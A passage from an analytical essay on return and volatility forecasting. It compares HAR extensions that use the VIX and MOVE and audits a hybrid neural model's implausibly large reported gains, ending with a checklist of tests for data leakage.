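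The results also depend on the period. From 1990 to 2016, the typical alpha across the variants was close to zero. With trading costs of 0.1%, even the revised method as published had no significant alpha in those years. In *Daily Returns Predictability*, Messore (2025) extended the data to 2024 and again found that labels based only on past data produce more pockets, which are shorter and contain less predictability.

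Returns may well be more predictable in some periods, but the evidence that an investor could have found and used those periods is weak, especially since 1990.

### Volatility forecasts when the VIX is high

Claims about volatility are easier to believe because volatility is much more predictable than returns. Deep and colleagues compared several extensions of HAR on their 115 American shares. The table shows how much each extension reduced HAR's mean squared error, measured on the logarithm of variance. The full model adds the VIX, the MOVE index (the bond market's counterpart to the VIX), and all the measures of persistence and roughness.

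| Model | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR with the VIX and MOVE | 5.1% | 7.7% | 3.7% |
| HAR with each share's own persistence and roughness | −0.5% | 0.0% | −0.3% |
| Full model | 4.6% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| Random forest with the same inputs | 0.4% | 2.2% | −5.3% |
| Boosted trees with the same inputs | −13.4% | −9.9% | −19.2% |

Most of the gain comes from adding the VIX and MOVE, which anyone can look up. The measures of persistence help mainly at the 22-day horizon, where they raise the gain from 3.7% to 5.5%. Boosted trees did worse than HAR at every horizon even though they had the full model's inputs, and Deep and colleagues suspect overfitting.

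The full model's gains differ by regime:

| Regime | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIX in its lowest quarter | 2.0% | 6.6% | 9.7% |
| VIX in its highest quarter | 11.8% | 17.9% | 8.8% |
| March to December 2020 | 6.8% | 18.9% | 17.5% |

The gains at one and five days are much larger when the VIX is high. The gains at 22 days are slightly smaller when it is high, although Deep and colleagues expected persistence to help most at long horizons and in stress. The gain of 17.5% in 2020 comes from a single episode. The VIX and MOVE alone account for 16.1 of the 17.9 points gained at five days in high-VIX periods, which makes sense because option prices react quickly to news.

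Deep and colleagues also name the 2008 crisis among the periods with the largest gains, but their out-of-sample forecasts start in mid-2013, so the crisis can't support the claim.

A model with extra inputs can improve on HAR by more in stress even if volatility is harder to forecast then. Suppose HAR's mean squared error is 1.0 in calm markets and 1.5 in stress, and the model with extra inputs cuts that error by 6.6% in calm markets and 17.9% in stress. That model's error still rises from 0.93 in calm markets to 1.23 in stress.

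### Auditing a 42% improvement

Gnandi and colleagues report a much larger gain in forecasting daily returns. Their hybrid model uses a neural network, trained on a linear model's past errors, to correct that model's forecasts. On average across the six funds, its RMSE is 34% lower than the benchmark's over the full test and 42% lower in the COVID regime. They conclude that returns contain more nonlinear predictability in periods of stress.

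It helps to convert these figures into R-squared. If a model cuts RMSE by a share $c$, its R-squared over the benchmark is

$$R^2 = 1 - (1-c)^2$$

For SPY, forecast error falls by 35.1% overall and 40.7% in the COVID regime, which implies R-squared values of 58% and 65%. By comparison, the highest R-squared in Aarab's monthly tests is 11%, and the pocket regressions explain about 0.1% of daily variation. The conventional model in Rahimikia and colleagues' study did slightly worse than a forecast of zero.

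The next table shows what different R-squared values would mean for a trader who buys the fund when the forecast is positive and shorts it when the forecast is negative. It assumes normally distributed returns that average zero, well-calibrated forecasts and no trading costs.

| Daily R-squared | Cut in RMSE | Days with the right direction | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 51% | 0.4 |
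| 1% | 0.5% | 53% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 5% | 60% | 4.1 |
| 58% | 35% | 78% | 12 |
| 65% | 41% | 80% | 13 |

The American stock market's long-run Sharpe ratio has been about 0.4. At an R-squared of 58% and SPY's usual volatility in the test, the trader would gain almost 0.9% on an average day, in a fund that thousands of professionals trade. Such a result needs much stronger evidence than a table of RMSEs, although it doesn't prove there was an error.

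The link to stress is also weaker than Gnandi and colleagues suggest. They report the largest gains during COVID and the energy shock after the invasion of Ukraine. But the average gain in the energy shock was 28.3%, the lowest of any regime and below the 29.3% in what they call normal periods. Only the COVID regime stands out. For SPY, the reported figures imply an R-squared of about 52% on all days outside that regime, so the gains are just as hard to explain in calmer markets.

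The hybrid's linear part can be an ordinary linear model, which has an RMSE of 1.44% for SPY, or a version that allows for extreme returns, which has an RMSE of 1.43%. The two models presumably make very similar errors. Yet when the same type of neural network learns from those errors, the RMSE falls to 1.30% with the ordinary model and to 0.93% with the other.

The second is in the table of Diebold–Mariano statistics, which compares the hybrid with 13 other models. In two pairs of rows, the statistics are identical for all six funds, although the two models in each pair have different RMSEs. This could be a copying mistake that affects nothing else.

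Gnandi and colleagues describe a test that should prevent leaks, because both parts of the hybrid use only past data. But a correct description doesn't guarantee correct code, as the pockets dispute showed. A reader with the code and the daily forecasts could check the following.

1. Compare the forecasts with returns on the largest days. A forecast of anything close to −12% for 16 March 2020 would need an explanation. Gnandi and colleagues say the forecasts stay "closely aligned" with actual returns even in volatile periods, which is unusual for daily returns.
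2. Check the dates of the network's inputs. The errors it uses to forecast Monday's return should end with Friday's. Shifting the inputs back by one more day should reduce the gain only modestly if it comes from patterns that last for several days.
3. Find out why the two similar linear models lead to such different results, starting with how the code calculates and stores their errors.
4. Run the whole program on random returns that nobody could forecast. R-squared should be zero or slightly negative.
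5. Confirm that the choice of settings, the scaling of the inputs and the decision when to stop training never used test days.
6. Add a forecast of zero to the comparison, and recalculate the Diebold–Mariano statistics from the daily errors.
7. See whether the gain is spread evenly over the days. SPY's mean absolute error falls by 51%, much more than its RMSE, so the hybrid may be almost exactly right on many days and far off on a few. If the accurate days follow a pattern, such as their distance from the last retraining, that would be a clue to the cause.
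8. Repeat the test on data from after November 2023, when the sample ends, without changing any settings.

The random-returns test is probably the best place to start. It needs no market data or assumptions about how predictable returns should be, and it can detect many kinds of leak even if no one has found the faulty line of code.
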